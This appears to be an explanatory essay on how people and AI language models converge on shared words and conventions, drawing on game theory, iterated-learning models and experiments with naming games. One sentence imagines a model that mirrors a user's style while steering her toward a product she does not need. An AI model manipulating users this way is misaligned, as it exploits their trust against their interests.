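# Mutual adaptation between people and AI systems: who converges on whom

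## What are coordination games, and how can either side do the converging?

People and the AI systems they talk to can become more alike over time in the words they use, how they carry out shared tasks, and perhaps their opinions. Most of these systems are large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Either side can shift toward the other. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides the simplest tool for thinking about which side has shifted.

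In a coordination game, each party does best by matching the other, and there is more than one way to match. Suppose a person and an AI system repeatedly have to refer to the same object, and each can call it a "cup" or a "mug". Each earns one point if they use the same word and nothing if they use different words. The first number in each cell is the person's payoff and the second is the AI's.

| | AI uses "cup" | AI uses "mug" |
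|---|---|---|
| **Person uses "cup"** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Person uses "mug"** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A language model has no obvious stake in whether anyone understands it, so the AI's points represent what its training favors. Developers adjust these models toward replies that people rate well, and Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* that such ratings could push a model toward its users' expressions. The parallel with the person's points is loose, because talking takes effort for a person, while a model, as the paper also points out, is under no comparable pressure to be brief.

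In the cell where both use "cup", either party would drop from one point to none by switching to "mug" alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither party can gain by changing its own choice while the other's stays the same. The cell where both use "mug" is also a Nash equilibrium. These two outcomes are stable, but there is a third equilibrium that is not, in which each party tosses a coin and they match half the time. If one party leans even slightly toward "cup", the other does best by using "cup" every time.

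The payoffs don't favour either equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the same table with two restaurants in place of two words. In that case, the theory of John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, a well-known attempt to pick out an equilibrium by reasoning alone, has both diners choose at random. Something outside the table, such as habit, history or a quirk of psychology, has to break the tie.

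Now start from a mismatch, with the person using "mug" and the AI using "cup". The person can switch, and both end on "cup". The AI can switch, and both end on "mug". Each repair takes one change by one party and earns both the same. (If both switch at once they have merely swapped words, and they miss each other again.)

Real parties usually have a favourite. Suppose matching on "mug" is worth 2 to the person and 1 to the AI, and matching on "cup" is worth 1 to the person and 2 to the AI. Both matches are still stable. Let *p* be the probability that the AI will use "cup". The person then earns 2(1 − *p*) on average from "mug" and *p* from "cup", so the person does better by switching to "cup" only if *p* is greater than 2/3. The same calculation applies to the AI, with the words reversed. Each side does best to keep its own word until it is fairly sure that the other will not switch, and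 the payoffs still do not determine which side will switch.

### Lewis on convention

In practice people settle such ties all the time. The standard account of how they do it comes from *Convention* (1969), in which the American philosopher David Lewis took up an old puzzle about language. Words seem to mean what they do by convention, since "cup" could have meant something else. But conventions look like agreements, and people would have needed words to make the first agreement about words. Lewis argued that a convention needs no agreement. It is one of several workable solutions to a recurring coordination game, and it lasts because everyone expects the others to follow it.

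In Lewis's first definition of a convention, everyone in the population follows a regularity, expects everyone else to follow it, and prefers to follow it if the others do. One of his examples came from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the local telephone system used to cut off every call after three minutes. Residents fell into a pattern in which the original caller rang back while the other party waited. The reverse rule would have worked almost as well, but the actual one lasted for a decade or so because each resident expected the person at the other end to follow it. Lewis's fuller definition adds that some other regularity would also have worked, and that all of this is common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

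A convention can begin by luck, by explicit agreement, or because one option stands out. Lewis, following the economist Thomas Schelling, called this last quality salience. Schelling asked people when and where they would try to meet a friend in New York if the two could not consult beforehand, and most chose noon at Grand Central Station. Once a choice has worked, precedent makes it stand out the next time. The philosopher Brian Skyrms has argued from mathematical models of signalling that salience isn't necessary, since a population can settle on one system or another purely because of the chance mix of tendencies it began with.

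Lewis himself noticed that a precedent can be followed in more than one way, which could matter a good deal when the two parties are very different. Suppose Ann phoned Ben yesterday, the line failed, and Ann rang back. Today Ben phones Ann and the line fails again. Following the precedent could mean that Ann rings back, or that Ben does because he is now the original caller. People get by because they mostly notice the same analogies. The economist Robert Sugden, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, argues that two parties can learn to coordinate from a common past only if they extrapolate from it in the same way, so they need to have solved one coordination problem before they can solve the next. Whether people and language models extrapolate alike is an empirical question. Jones and colleagues raise the possibility that they do not, because the two may perceive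 and sort things differently.

Lewis was writing about people, and he defined convention in terms of their expectations and preferences. It is disputed whether a language model has either. Some of his critics, though, had already argued that participants need to meet fewer requirements. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated community that believes its language is the only possible one, and argued that its members still speak by convention. In some laboratory signalling games, people's behaviour also fits models that assume the players do very little reasoning. Under a less demanding definition of this kind, a language model can take part in a convention if it assigns a high probability to the word its partner will use and produces that word itself.

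### Accommodation, entrainment and alignment

Linguists and psychologists have studied the same phenomenon in ordinary conversation. In what they call accommodation, a speaker shifts toward the way the other party speaks. This can happen in anything from pronunciation to word choice, according to *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026), which looks for it on both sides of conversations between people and language models. Social psychologists also study the opposite adjustment, in which speakers change their style to stress a difference.

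Lexical entrainment is the narrower case, as with the cup and the mug, in which one party adopts the other's word for a thing. Different pairs of people often settle on different words for the same object, but each pair tends to keep its word, as one would expect in a game with several stable outcomes. Researchers commonly measure entrainment by counting how many words from earlier descriptions of an object reappear in later ones. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026), a study of how people and image-reading models refer to pictured baskets, uses this measure but also considers whether the descriptions get shorter, because partners can repeat each other's words without becoming more efficient. A count of repeated words is also the same whichever partner introduced them, so showing who adopted whose word requires a record of the order of turns.

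Psychologists often call this kind of similarity "alignment". In psycholinguistics, the word means that two speakers come to share mental representations, from sounds and grammar up to their picture of the situation they are discussing. AI researchers use it differently, and Knoeferle, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?*, remark that its meaning in that field is unsettled. Some people mean that a model follows instructions well, others that it respects its users' values. A model can be aligned in the psycholinguistic sense without being aligned in the AI sense, and vice versa. It might pick up a user's word "mug", her spelling and her short sentences, and still steer her toward a product she does not need. Another might do exactly what she would want in a style nothing like hers. In what follows, "alignment" means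 only the match between what an AI system pursues or endorses and what people value, and "accommodation" means similarity of speech.

### One match, several histories

A match between an AI and its users doesn't show whether the AI moved, the people moved, or both did. Developers generally want their systems to fit the people who use them, so it is natural to take a good fit as a sign that the system has learned, but the fit alone doesn't establish this. Suppose a survey finds that a group of people and a model both use "cup" for 60 per cent of the vessels they mention and "mug" for the rest. That result could have come about in at least these three ways.

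| What happened | People's use of "cup" at the start | Model's use of "cup" at the start | Both at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model moved | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| The people moved | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Both moved | 40% | 80% | 60% |

The last column is identical in every row, so someone who has only the final survey cannot tell which history led to it. To work out how much of the gap each side closed, they would need to know where each began. The same problem affects any score that rewards agreement between a model's output and people's current habits or judgements. The score rises by the same amount whether the model learns to match its users better or the users drift toward the model.

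People could plausibly be the ones who converge on a language model. Knoeferle and colleagues describe a model's style as the product of statistical averaging over many instances of language, and suggest that users who adjust to it may over time lose some of the variety that comes with age, gender or a multilingual background. They offer this as a conjecture, and even the existence of a distinct model style is an "if" in their text. They also allow that the loss might not matter much in dealings with a machine. But the mechanism they propose is ordinary accommodation, the adjustment people make to one another's language all the time.

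Whole populations do switch conventions, and in written Spanish a machine may have prompted one such switch. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (Ye and Zino, 2024) traces two spellings of the adverb meaning "only" through Google's corpus of digitised books. Writers used "solo" at the start of the nineteenth century, changed to "sólo" toward its end, and returned to "solo" in the 2010s. Ye and Zino suggest that the unaccented form may have won because it is easier to type on American keyboards. If they are right, people and keyboards now fit each other better only because people changed. The book data alone cannot confirm that cause, since they show only that the spelling changed.

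### When a model can move

Unlike a keyboard, a language model can adapt, but only in certain ways and at certain times. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters, which are billions of stored numbers, to improve the predictions. They then adjust the parameters further so that the model tends to produce replies that human raters prefer. After that, the parameters normally stay fixed while people use the model, and it adapts within a conversation by using the text of that conversation, which it processes again as it composes each reply.

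This last process is in-context adaptation, and it can lead a whole group of models to a shared convention without changing any parameter. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 copies of a language model play a naming game much like the one with the cup and the mug. In each game, two copies drawn at random each chose a name from a list of ten, gaining points if the names matched and losing points if they did not. Each copy's only memory was a written record of its last five games, which the researchers placed in its prompt, the text it reads before answering. The prompt did not mention a wider group. Even so, every group agreed on a single name, within about 15 rounds of play across the group for three of the four models tested. In a version with only two names, a copy that had succeeded in its first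 game repeated the winning name 99.4 per cent of the time, and a copy that had failed switched 97.3 per cent of the time. This pattern is close to Lewis's picture of precedent.

The memory features of current assistants usually work in a similar way. The assistant saves notes about a user, or looks up passages from earlier conversations, and the software adds them to the prompt of a new one. If a user always says "mug", the assistant may therefore use that word from the first line of a conversation next week. The parameters are still the same for everyone, and the adaptation is lost if the user deletes the notes. A more lasting change can come later if the developer trains another version on conversations it has collected.

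Who can move, and by how much, therefore depends on the stretch of time in view, and three time scales need separating.

The shortest is one conversation. Both parties can adjust within minutes, the person by ordinary accommodation and the model by in-context adaptation.

Adaptation can also happen across one person's many conversations, over weeks or years. The person carries habits from one conversation to the next, including conversations with other people, while the model starts fresh each time except for whatever a memory feature supplies. Over a year, the person's wording could move toward the model's while the model's parameters stay fixed, and the model's behavior within single conversations might not reveal this.

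On the longest timescale, successive versions of a model interact with a whole population. The model can change deeply on this timescale because developers can train each new version on newer text and ratings. Each version starts from language that others already use, somewhat like a child learning grammar. But some of the people who wrote that text and gave those ratings may have spent years talking to earlier versions, so a new model that fits its users closely may be fitting habits that earlier versions helped to form.

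## Why do children end up speaking like their community, and does the reason hold for machines?

A child learning a first language joins a coordination game that everyone around her already plays well. The adults share thousands of words and a grammar, and within a few years she speaks much as they do. She does nearly all the adapting during her childhood, but languages also change over many generations in ways that make them easier for children to learn. One explanation of why children succeed relies on this slower change.

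### Learning about nature and learning to coordinate

Chater and Christiansen (2010), in *Language Acquisition Meets Language Evolution*, start from the problem of induction, in which a learner has to draw a general conclusion from limited examples. They distinguish two forms by what makes an answer correct. In N-induction, the learner is working out how some part of the natural world behaves. A child who wants to catch a ball has to anticipate where it will go, and physics determines whether she is right, whatever other children believe. In C-induction, the learner is trying to do as others do, which is how conventions are learned. A nod means "yes" in Northern Europe and "no" in Greece, so a child gets nodding right by nodding as the people around her do.

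Chater and Christiansen argue that C-induction, in which the learner has to match other people, is far easier than learning about nature, and a sequence of numbers shows why. Suppose a natural process has produced 1, 2, 3. The next number could be 4, but the process might instead count back down, stay at 3, or add the last two numbers to get 5. All of these fit the data. Most people lean toward 4, but the process doesn't depend on what people find natural, so this bias may well mislead them. Now suppose the task is to continue the sequence as other people would. Nearly everyone goes on with 4, 5, 6. The first three numbers are no more informative about the rest of the sequence than before, but the learner's bias is now a good guide because other people share it. Schelling's puzzle about meeting in New York is easy for the same reason.

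On this view, language is a very clear case of C-induction. There is no true English apart from the English that people speak. Today's speakers learned it from earlier speakers, who as children had much the same memory, hearing and habits of thought as children do now. When those earlier children met an ambiguous pattern, they resolved it in the way that came naturally, and their guesses became part of the language. Forms that were hard to learn, say or understand tended to drop out. A child today who guesses in the way that comes naturally will therefore tend to guess right. It matters very little which patterns children find natural, as long as each generation finds the same ones natural.

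Chater and Christiansen argue against Universal Grammar, the linguist Noam Chomsky's theory that children learn language so well because they are born with a set of abstract grammatical principles. They doubt that such principles could have evolved. Linguistic conventions change much faster than genes, so they would have changed before genes could adapt to them. Populations that lived apart would also have adapted to their own languages, yet any infant seems about equally ready to learn any language. They conclude that the fit between brains and languages arose mainly because languages changed to suit brains.

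Chater and Christiansen's test case is a rule about pronouns that linguists have often thought too arbitrary for a child to learn. In "John saw himself", the person seen is John, while in "John saw him" it must be somebody else. They suggest that two general habits could produce most of this pattern. Listeners try to work out what a word refers to as soon as they can, so they immediately take "himself" to mean John. And since "himself" is the more specific word, a speaker who says "him" instead implies that she means another person. The rule may not be universal, since the Old English equivalent of "he saw him" could mean that he saw himself.

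The brain may not fully explain why languages fit their learners. *The brain plus the cultural transmission mechanism determine the nature of language* (Smith, Kirby and Smith, 2008), a broadly friendly commentary on an article by Christiansen and Chater, points out that every learner hears a finite number of sentences but has to be able to produce an unlimited number. Only patterns that a learner can rebuild from a sample will survive this bottleneck. The bottleneck comes from how language passes between people, and it would be different for a language model, which developers can train on far more text than a child could hear.

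### The charge of circularity

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad objected to the same article from the other side in *Why and How the Problem of the Evolution of Universal Grammar (UG)* (2008). He argues that children almost never make or hear mistakes that break the deep rules of grammar. Since nobody corrects such mistakes, he concludes that children cannot have learned the rules by trial and error and must be born with them. If Christiansen and Chater reply that only learnable languages survived, Harnad argues, they are assuming brains that could already learn exactly those languages, which is the ability they needed to explain. He compares this to saying that people are born knowing chess because the only games to survive were those that people could play without learning them.

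Chater and Christiansen answer that the biases are older than language and evolved for other purposes. For example, the ability to process sequences may have served planning and movement, and the ability to read other minds may have served social life, before either shaped a grammar. In their response, printed with the commentary by Smith and colleagues, they also argue to Harnad that a Universal Grammar simple enough to have arisen by accident would be too simple to explain what children know, while one rich enough to explain it would be vanishingly unlikely to arise that way.

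The answer breaks the circle only if general biases of this sort are enough to produce the rules that children follow. The pronoun case makes that plausible but doesn't prove it, and Chater and Christiansen themselves call such evolutionary accounts incomplete. The dispute matters less than it may seem to for the direction of convergence, because both sides hold that children come to language with strong biases in common. They disagree about where the biases came from, but on either account a learner without them is at a disadvantage.

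### A learner with different biases

Chater and Christiansen remark that a child would find grammar extraordinarily hard to learn if it had come from intelligent aliens. Conversely, human language should be closer to a problem of N-induction for a learner whose biases are not human. Such a learner's natural guess is not especially likely to be right, so it needs more examples to rule out the alternatives.

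Language models are trained on a great many examples of human language. With enough text, even a learner with very odd biases can match the patterns in it, so a model's fluent English is poor evidence that it started with biases anything like a child's. Differences are more likely to show where examples are few, as when a user coins a name for something mid-conversation, which is the situation reference games test. They may not show even there, because the model has by then formed expectations from human writing, and these may be close to human ones whatever biases it started with.

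Languages fit children because children's guesses shape what the next children hear. If many of the learners who supply examples to others have biases different from children's, the same process should gradually fit the language to them too. Chater and Christiansen do not apply this to machines, but it follows from their account. A machine can affect the language this way only if others learn from its output. A program that only transcribes speech has hardly any such influence, however well it has learned English, whereas a chat assistant writes sentences that people read and that developers may use to train later models.

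### Children who regularise and adults who simplify

Human learners can change the language they are taught. In an experiment published in 2005, Carla Hudson Kam and Elissa Newport taught an artificial language with an inconsistent grammar to adults and to children aged five to seven. The adults produced only the constructions they had heard, while the children regularised the language, making it more consistent than the examples they had learned from. Joseph Toscano and co-authors describe this result in another of the commentaries printed with that of Smith and colleagues. They report Hudson Kam and Newport's explanation that adults and children bring different histories of learning to the task.

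Something similar seems to happen in whole communities. Creoles form when children grow up hearing an inconsistent mixture of languages and acquire a consistent language from it. In Nicaragua, deaf children with little exposure to any established language created a sign language within three decades. Al-Sayyid Bedouin Sign Language, another new language, soon settled on subject-object-verb word order. Chater and Christiansen attribute the consistency to general limits on learning and processing, while the linguist Derek Bickerton took creoles as evidence for innate grammar. Either way, learners' biases had more influence because little established usage constrained them.

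Adults who learn a second language have other biases, including habits carried over from their first. Gary Lupyan and Rick Dale looked for the effects of these biases in *Language Structure Is Partly Determined by Social Structure* (2010), a statistical comparison of more than 2,000 languages. Languages with more speakers tended to have simpler systems of word endings and to express the same distinctions with separate words. They suggested that widely spoken languages attract more adult learners, who struggle with elaborate endings, so the endings gradually disappear. If they are right, this is a human precedent for a language adapting to a new class of learner.

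The evidence is indirect, however. Lupyan and Dale used population size, geographical spread and the number of neighbouring languages rather than counts of adult learners. When Alexander Koplenig (2019) used estimates of the share of non-native speakers, he found that a language's structure was related to its number of speakers but apparently not to the share who were non-native, so large languages may be simpler for some other reason.

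### When every learner has the same prior

To see how far a bias can carry a language, researchers build mathematical models of iterated learning, in which each learner's output is the next learner's input. The learners in these models are usually Bayesian. Each begins with a prior, written P(*h*), that gives the probability of every possible language *h* before any data. After hearing some sentences *d*, the learner revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

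P(*h* | *d*) ∝ P(*d* | *h*) P(*h*)

The result is called the posterior. A language gains probability if it was likely to produce the sentences that the learner heard.

Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007 that under certain conditions the languages in such a chain end up distributed exactly as in the learners' prior. If the prior gives a language a probability of 60 per cent, then in the long run the chain uses it 60 per cent of the time. Neither the starting language nor the amount of data each learner receives changes this distribution. Smith (2009) explains in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* that the result assumes everyone learns from a single person in the previous generation and samples a language at random in proportion to its posterior probability. It also assumes that all the learners have the same prior and a correct idea of how their data arose.

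The core of the proof is short. Suppose that the teacher's language is a random draw from the prior. The learner then hears data *d* with probability P(*d*) = Σ P(*d* | *h*) P(*h*), summing over languages. The probability that the learner adopts some language *h*′ is

Σ P(*h*′ | *d*) P(*d*) = Σ P(*d* | *h*′) P(*h*′) = P(*h*′),

summing over possible data. The learner's language is therefore also a random draw from the prior, and so is that of the next learner, and so on. A chain that starts elsewhere drifts toward this state, provided that learners can in principle get from any language to any other. So although each learner converges on the one before, the language converges on the learners.

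This result fails if learners always adopt the most probable language instead of sampling, because the chain then exaggerates their prior. Smith and colleagues note that learners with very different strengths of preference can then end up with the same spread of languages, so one cannot safely infer the strength of learners' biases from their language.

The outcome also depends on whether learners have several teachers. Smith simulated a large population with two grammars, A and B. Every learner's prior gave A a probability of 60 per cent, and speakers used the wrong form 5 per cent of the time. When each learner heard three sentences from one speaker, A's share settled at 60 per cent. When each sentence could come from a different speaker, a population that began evenly divided ended with about 98 per cent using A. But if less than about 45 per cent used A at the start, B took over, even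 though every learner's prior favored A.

This happens because even a small majority in the sample is strong evidence for one grammar. If two sentences out of three fit A, they favor A by 19 to 1. Smith's learners had to choose a single grammar, and he acknowledges that learners who realized their data came from different people might behave differently. Still, most people learn from many speakers, and in a community like Smith's an established form can persist despite newcomers' biases.

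### When learners have different priors

People and language models may well have different priors, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. *When extremists win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2017) presents an example. Learners in a chain estimate how often sentences follow some grammatical rule, such as adding a plural ending. Each hears ten sentences from the previous learner, then produces ten for the next.

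Each learner's prior is a Beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a proportion. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior has the same effect as having already heard *a* sentences that follow the rule and *b* that do not. The learner expects a proportion *a*/(*a* + *b*) of sentences to follow the rule, and the larger *a* + *b* is, the more new data it takes to change that expectation. Half the learners have a Beta(1, 10) prior, equivalent to eleven earlier sentences, and expect 9 per cent of sentences to follow the rule. The other half have a Beta(2, 1) prior, equivalent to three earlier sentences, and expect 67 per cent.

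The average of the two expectations is 38 per cent, and one might suppose that a mixed chain would settle there. To find where it does settle, let *p* be the long-run proportion of sentences that follow the rule. A learner then hears 10*p* such sentences on average. A strongly biased learner adds one imaginary sentence that follows the rule, giving 1 + 10*p* out of a total of 21, and a weakly biased learner arrives at 2 + 10*p* out of 13. Half the learners are of each type and the proportion is no longer changing, so

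*p* = ½ [(1 + 10*p*)/21 + (2 + 10*p*)/13].

The solution is *p* ≈ 0.267, or about 27 per cent. Substituting this into the two fractions gives the rate at which each type uses the rule.

| | Strongly biased learners | Weakly biased learners |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Beta(1, 10) | Beta(2, 1) |
| Rate in a chain of their own type | 9% | 67% |
| Rate in the mixed chain | 17.5% | 36% |
| Weight given to the prior after ten sentences | 11/21, or 52% | 3/13, or 23% |

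The weakly biased learners have moved 31 percentage points from their prior expectation, while the strongly biased ones have moved less than 9. There are equal numbers of each type, and both follow Bayes' rule. They differ in how much weight they put on what they hear, as the bottom row shows.

The imbalance grows as learners hear more sentences. If each learner hears only one, the same calculation puts the mixed chain at 35 per cent, close to the simple average. With a hundred, it falls to 22 per cent, nearer still to what the strongly biased learners expect. More data brings the two types closer together, mostly because the weakly biased learners move. The fuller version of the study, *When extremists win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2018), finds the same pattern in a different model, where learners pass on numerical judgements.

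A small group with a strong preference can also have a large effect. In another of the 2018 simulations, 95 per cent of the learners had no preference about the rule and 5 per cent had a Beta(100, 1) prior strongly in its favor. On average, learners initially expected the rule to be followed 52 per cent of the time, yet the chain ended up following it almost 80 per cent of the time. That figure fits learners who hear a hundred sentences each; with ten sentences, the equation gives about 61 per cent. When learners chose the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling, nearly everyone had adopted the rule by the hundredth generation.

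However, strong priors do not always shift the average. When learners' priors are equally strong, or when strong views on one side balance those on the other, the members of a mixed chain become more alike but their average hardly changes. Navarro and colleagues also concede that the outcome is hard to predict without knowing the priors in detail. In the encyclopedia article *Iterated Learning*, Smith (2025) still describes the effect of mixed biases as an open question.

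Navarro and colleagues also ran an experiment with people. Before Australia's 2016 election, they asked 196 Americans recruited online and 124 students in Sydney to choose the next prime minister from four names. Each participant had to imagine that a friend who knew Australian politics, but had been drinking, recommended one of the four. The Americans took the advice 60 per cent of the time. The Australians chose Malcolm Turnbull 58 per cent of the time and paid little attention to the friend.

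The researchers then used the answers to simulate chains in which each participant's answer became the advice given to the next. Turnbull became the most common answer once Australians made up between 10 and 20 per cent of a chain. Americans chose him 30 per cent of the time in chains with only Americans, and 47 per cent of the time in chains that were 90 per cent Australian.

No one in this study gave advice in person, and the question was partly factual, which a point of grammar may not be. The Australians moved less because they knew more, so it made sense for the Americans to follow them. But the result would have been the same if the Australians had merely been stubborn, so the party that moves less is not necessarily better informed.

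### Are people's priors stronger, or the models'?

These calculations don't show whether people or machines would be the strongly biased learners. That has to be found out by observation or experiment, and the answer probably differs from one feature of language to the next. The models in Ashery and colleagues' naming games switched names readily after a failure, so their preference between the names was evidently weak. The same models might be much harder to shift from the sentence structure or level of politeness that their training favors. Similarly, an adult may pick up a colleague's name for a new gadget within minutes but keep the grammar of her first language for life.

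If a chain of iterated learning settles on its learners' prior, researchers can run one to measure that prior. Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths did this with the language model GPT-4 in 2024, feeding its answers back to it in new prompts. They found its priors broadly similar to people's in tasks such as estimating proportions and everyday quantities. Copies of one model meet the requirement of a shared prior better than any group of people could. They may not meet the sampling requirement, since software that always picks a model's most probable answer would tend to exaggerate the prior.

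Even if people and models had similar expectations on average, one side might adapt more readily than the other. A learner with a Beta(1, 1) prior and one with a Beta(100, 100) prior both expect a rule to hold half the time. After ten sentences that all follow the rule, the first expects it to hold 92 per cent of the time and the second only 52 per cent. To compare people with models on a given feature, researchers would need to show both the same examples and measure how much each one's expectations change.

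## What decides which side gives way?

When two parties adjust to each other, the one that adjusts faster usually changes more. But an adjustment has little lasting effect if the party that made it soon loses it. One party may also be unable to adjust, or may be talking to a million others at once.

### Speed of adjustment

Suppose a person uses "cup" for *x* per cent of the vessels she mentions and a machine uses it for *y* per cent. In each round of conversation, the person moves a fraction *a* of the way toward the machine's current figure, and the machine moves a fraction *b* of the way toward hers. After one round the new figures are

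*x*′ = *x* + *a*(*y* − *x*)

*y*′ = *y* − *b*(*y* − *x*).

Multiply the first line by *b* and the second by *a*, then add them. The two changes cancel, which leaves

*bx*′ + *ay*′ = *bx* + *ay*.

The quantity *b*·(person) + *a*·(machine) therefore stays the same however long the two go on talking. Meanwhile the gap between them shrinks by a factor of 1 − *a* − *b* each round. If *a* + *b* is less than 1, it shrinks steadily toward nothing, and both sides approach a common figure *z*. Since (*a* + *b*)*z* must equal *bx* + *ay* at the start, the person ends up having closed

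*a*/(*a* + *b*)

of the original gap, and the machine has closed the rest.

If *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.2, and the person starts at 20 per cent and the machine at 75, the person moves 1.1 points in the first round and the machine moves 11. After ten rounds about 92 per cent of the gap has closed, and the two are converging on 25 per cent. By the time they meet, the person will have moved 5 of the 55 points, or about 9 per cent of the way. Doubling both speeds would bring them together sooner without changing the split, which depends only on the ratio of the speeds.

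This is a very small example of the models that describe influence as repeated averaging. The statistician Morris DeGroot published the best-known one in 1974, and Ye and Zino note that later experiments with people have supported it. The fractions *a* and *b* play much the same role here as weak and strong priors did in the mixed chains of learners, although a Bayesian learner's fraction would shrink as its experience grew.

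### What each side keeps

The calculation assumes that both sides begin each round where they ended the last one. A chat assistant without a memory feature does so only within a conversation. If the speeds stay the same and each conversation runs long enough to close the gap, the person moves 1/11 of the current gap each time. If the machine then returns to 75 per cent and she keeps a tenth of her shift, the gap shrinks by 1/110 of its current size with each conversation. After *n* conversations, (109/110)ⁿ of the original gap remains.

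| Conversations | Person's use of "cup" afterwards | Machine's use at the next start | Original gap closed by the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 75% | 1% |
| 10 | 24.8% | 75% | 9% |
| 100 | 52.9% | 75% | 60% |
| 250 | 69.4% | 75% | 90% |

In every one of these conversations, the machine moves ten times as far as the person. Even in the hundredth, it moves about 20 points while she moves 2 and keeps only a fifth of a point. After 100 conversations, the person has closed most of the gap and the machine has closed none of it, so anyone who studied only single conversations would wrongly conclude that the machine does nearly all the adapting.

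The numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If a memory feature also preserved a tenth of the machine's shift, the person would again end up closing only 9 per cent of the gap. If it preserved only a hundredth, the machine would still carry forward exactly as much as the person does, because its shift is much larger, and the two would eventually meet halfway.

The effect of retraining would depend on when it happens. Suppose the developer trains a new version that exactly matches how people speak by then. If this happens after ten conversations, people have closed 9 per cent of the gap and the new version closes the other 91. After a hundred, people have closed 60 per cent and the new version closes the other 40. A real new version might not match its users at all, since developers also train it toward a style that raters prefer.

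The person's side of the model is also too simple, because she talks to other people, who may pull her back. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's extension of DeGroot's model allows for something like this by keeping everyone partly attached to their starting position. If the person slipped 1 per cent of the way back to her old usage after each conversation, she would level off a little short of halfway to the AI's usage, however many conversations she had.

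The July 2026 version of *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) includes an experiment that measured how much of a chatbot's wording people keep after a few minutes. In it, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to use only one word from each of nine pairs, such as "mug" and "cup". When participants described the pictures themselves, they used the chatbot's word 61 per cent of the time and the alternative 17 per cent. They then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles. When they described new pictures afterwards with no chatbot present, the figures were 58 and 23 per cent, so roughly four-fifths of the difference remained.

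That is far more than the tenth assumed above, but three minutes is very short. The participants were also describing the new pictures for an imagined future player of the same game, which gave them some reason to keep the game's vocabulary. The chatbot never adopted their words, so the experiment measures how far people adapt when the machine does not.

### Refusing to move

A side that doesn't adapt can benefit from it. In the earlier game, the person prefers to match on "mug" and the AI on "cup", and a match gives 2 points to the side that gets its preference and 1 to the other. The person should switch to "cup" once she is more than two-thirds sure that the AI will use it. If the AI plainly can't use any other word, she can be certain, so she switches and earns 1 point instead of nothing, while the AI gets 2. Thomas Schelling emphasized in his work on bargaining that being unable to give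 way can be an advantage.

A side that cannot adapt makes the other give way only if the other can see that it cannot. A person who thinks the AI may still switch to her word will keep saying "mug", and neither side earns anything while she waits. The same applies when the person is the one who cannot adapt, since an AI that can adapt does best to say "mug" to a user who obviously never says anything else. If neither can adapt, their words never match.

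A telephone menu that recognises only "cup" is committed in this sense, but a chat assistant mostly isn't, because it will say "mug" if a user asks it to. It also understands both words, so a user who keeps saying "mug" while the assistant says "cup" loses very little. The zeros in the payoff table are too low for that case, and commitment gives the assistant less power over the user because she gains so little by matching.

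### Committed minorities

When there are many players, a committed party can shift a convention without anyone knowing it is committed. For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Each group played a naming game like the one Ashery and colleagues later gave to language models. In each round, players named a face in a picture and won or lost ten cents. Every group soon settled on a name.

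A committed minority then began entering a different name and kept to it until the end. The researchers varied its size from 15 to 35 per cent of the players across ten groups. In the five groups where it made up 21 per cent or less, an average of only 6 per cent of the other players were using its name by the final round. In the five where it made up 25 per cent or more, at least 72 per cent of the others adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more member than the minority that failed.

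It isn't entirely clear whether the committed players were people or programs. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) call them "confederate participants" who all entered the same preset name, but don't specify whether a person or a script typed it (*Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*). The Sierra Club article *How Many People Do You Need to Change the Culture?* describes them as new participants, which suggests people. The other players couldn't distinguish them from anyone else, so the result shows what people do when some of their partners never change their choice, whether those partners are people or programs.

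The researchers explain the jump with a simple model. Each ordinary player remembers roughly the last twelve names that partners used and picks the most common. If 20 per cent of partners use the new name, the chance that it makes up at least seven of a player's last twelve is about 0.4 per cent. That chance rises to 1.4 per cent when 25 per cent of partners use the name, and to 3.9 per cent when 30 per cent do. Every player who switches raises the share that the others meet, which makes further switches more likely. In the simulations, these switches set off a cascade once the share passed about 24 per cent, while below that level the players who had switched tended to go back to the old name.

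The size of the minority needed depends on assumptions about players' memory and preferences. It is about 40 per cent if players remember a hundred partners, but little more than 10 per cent if they remember only four. In Centola and colleagues' simulations, a minority of under 10 per cent could win if everyone liked its convention twice as much as the old one. A larger minority could win even when the others liked the old convention twice as much. The supplement reports that last result only for simulated players with altered payoffs, but the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change* presents it as though the researchers had paid people double or triple for keeping the old name.

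Centola and colleagues warn that 25 per cent is not a universal figure, and other estimates differ widely. Ashery and colleagues cite theoretical models with thresholds from 10 to 40 per cent, along with observational work suggesting that minorities as small as 0.3 per cent have set off substantial changes in language or society. In their own groups of language models, they also added copies committed to a rival name. Overturning the name that copies of a model tended to converge on anyway took a larger minority than overturning the other name.

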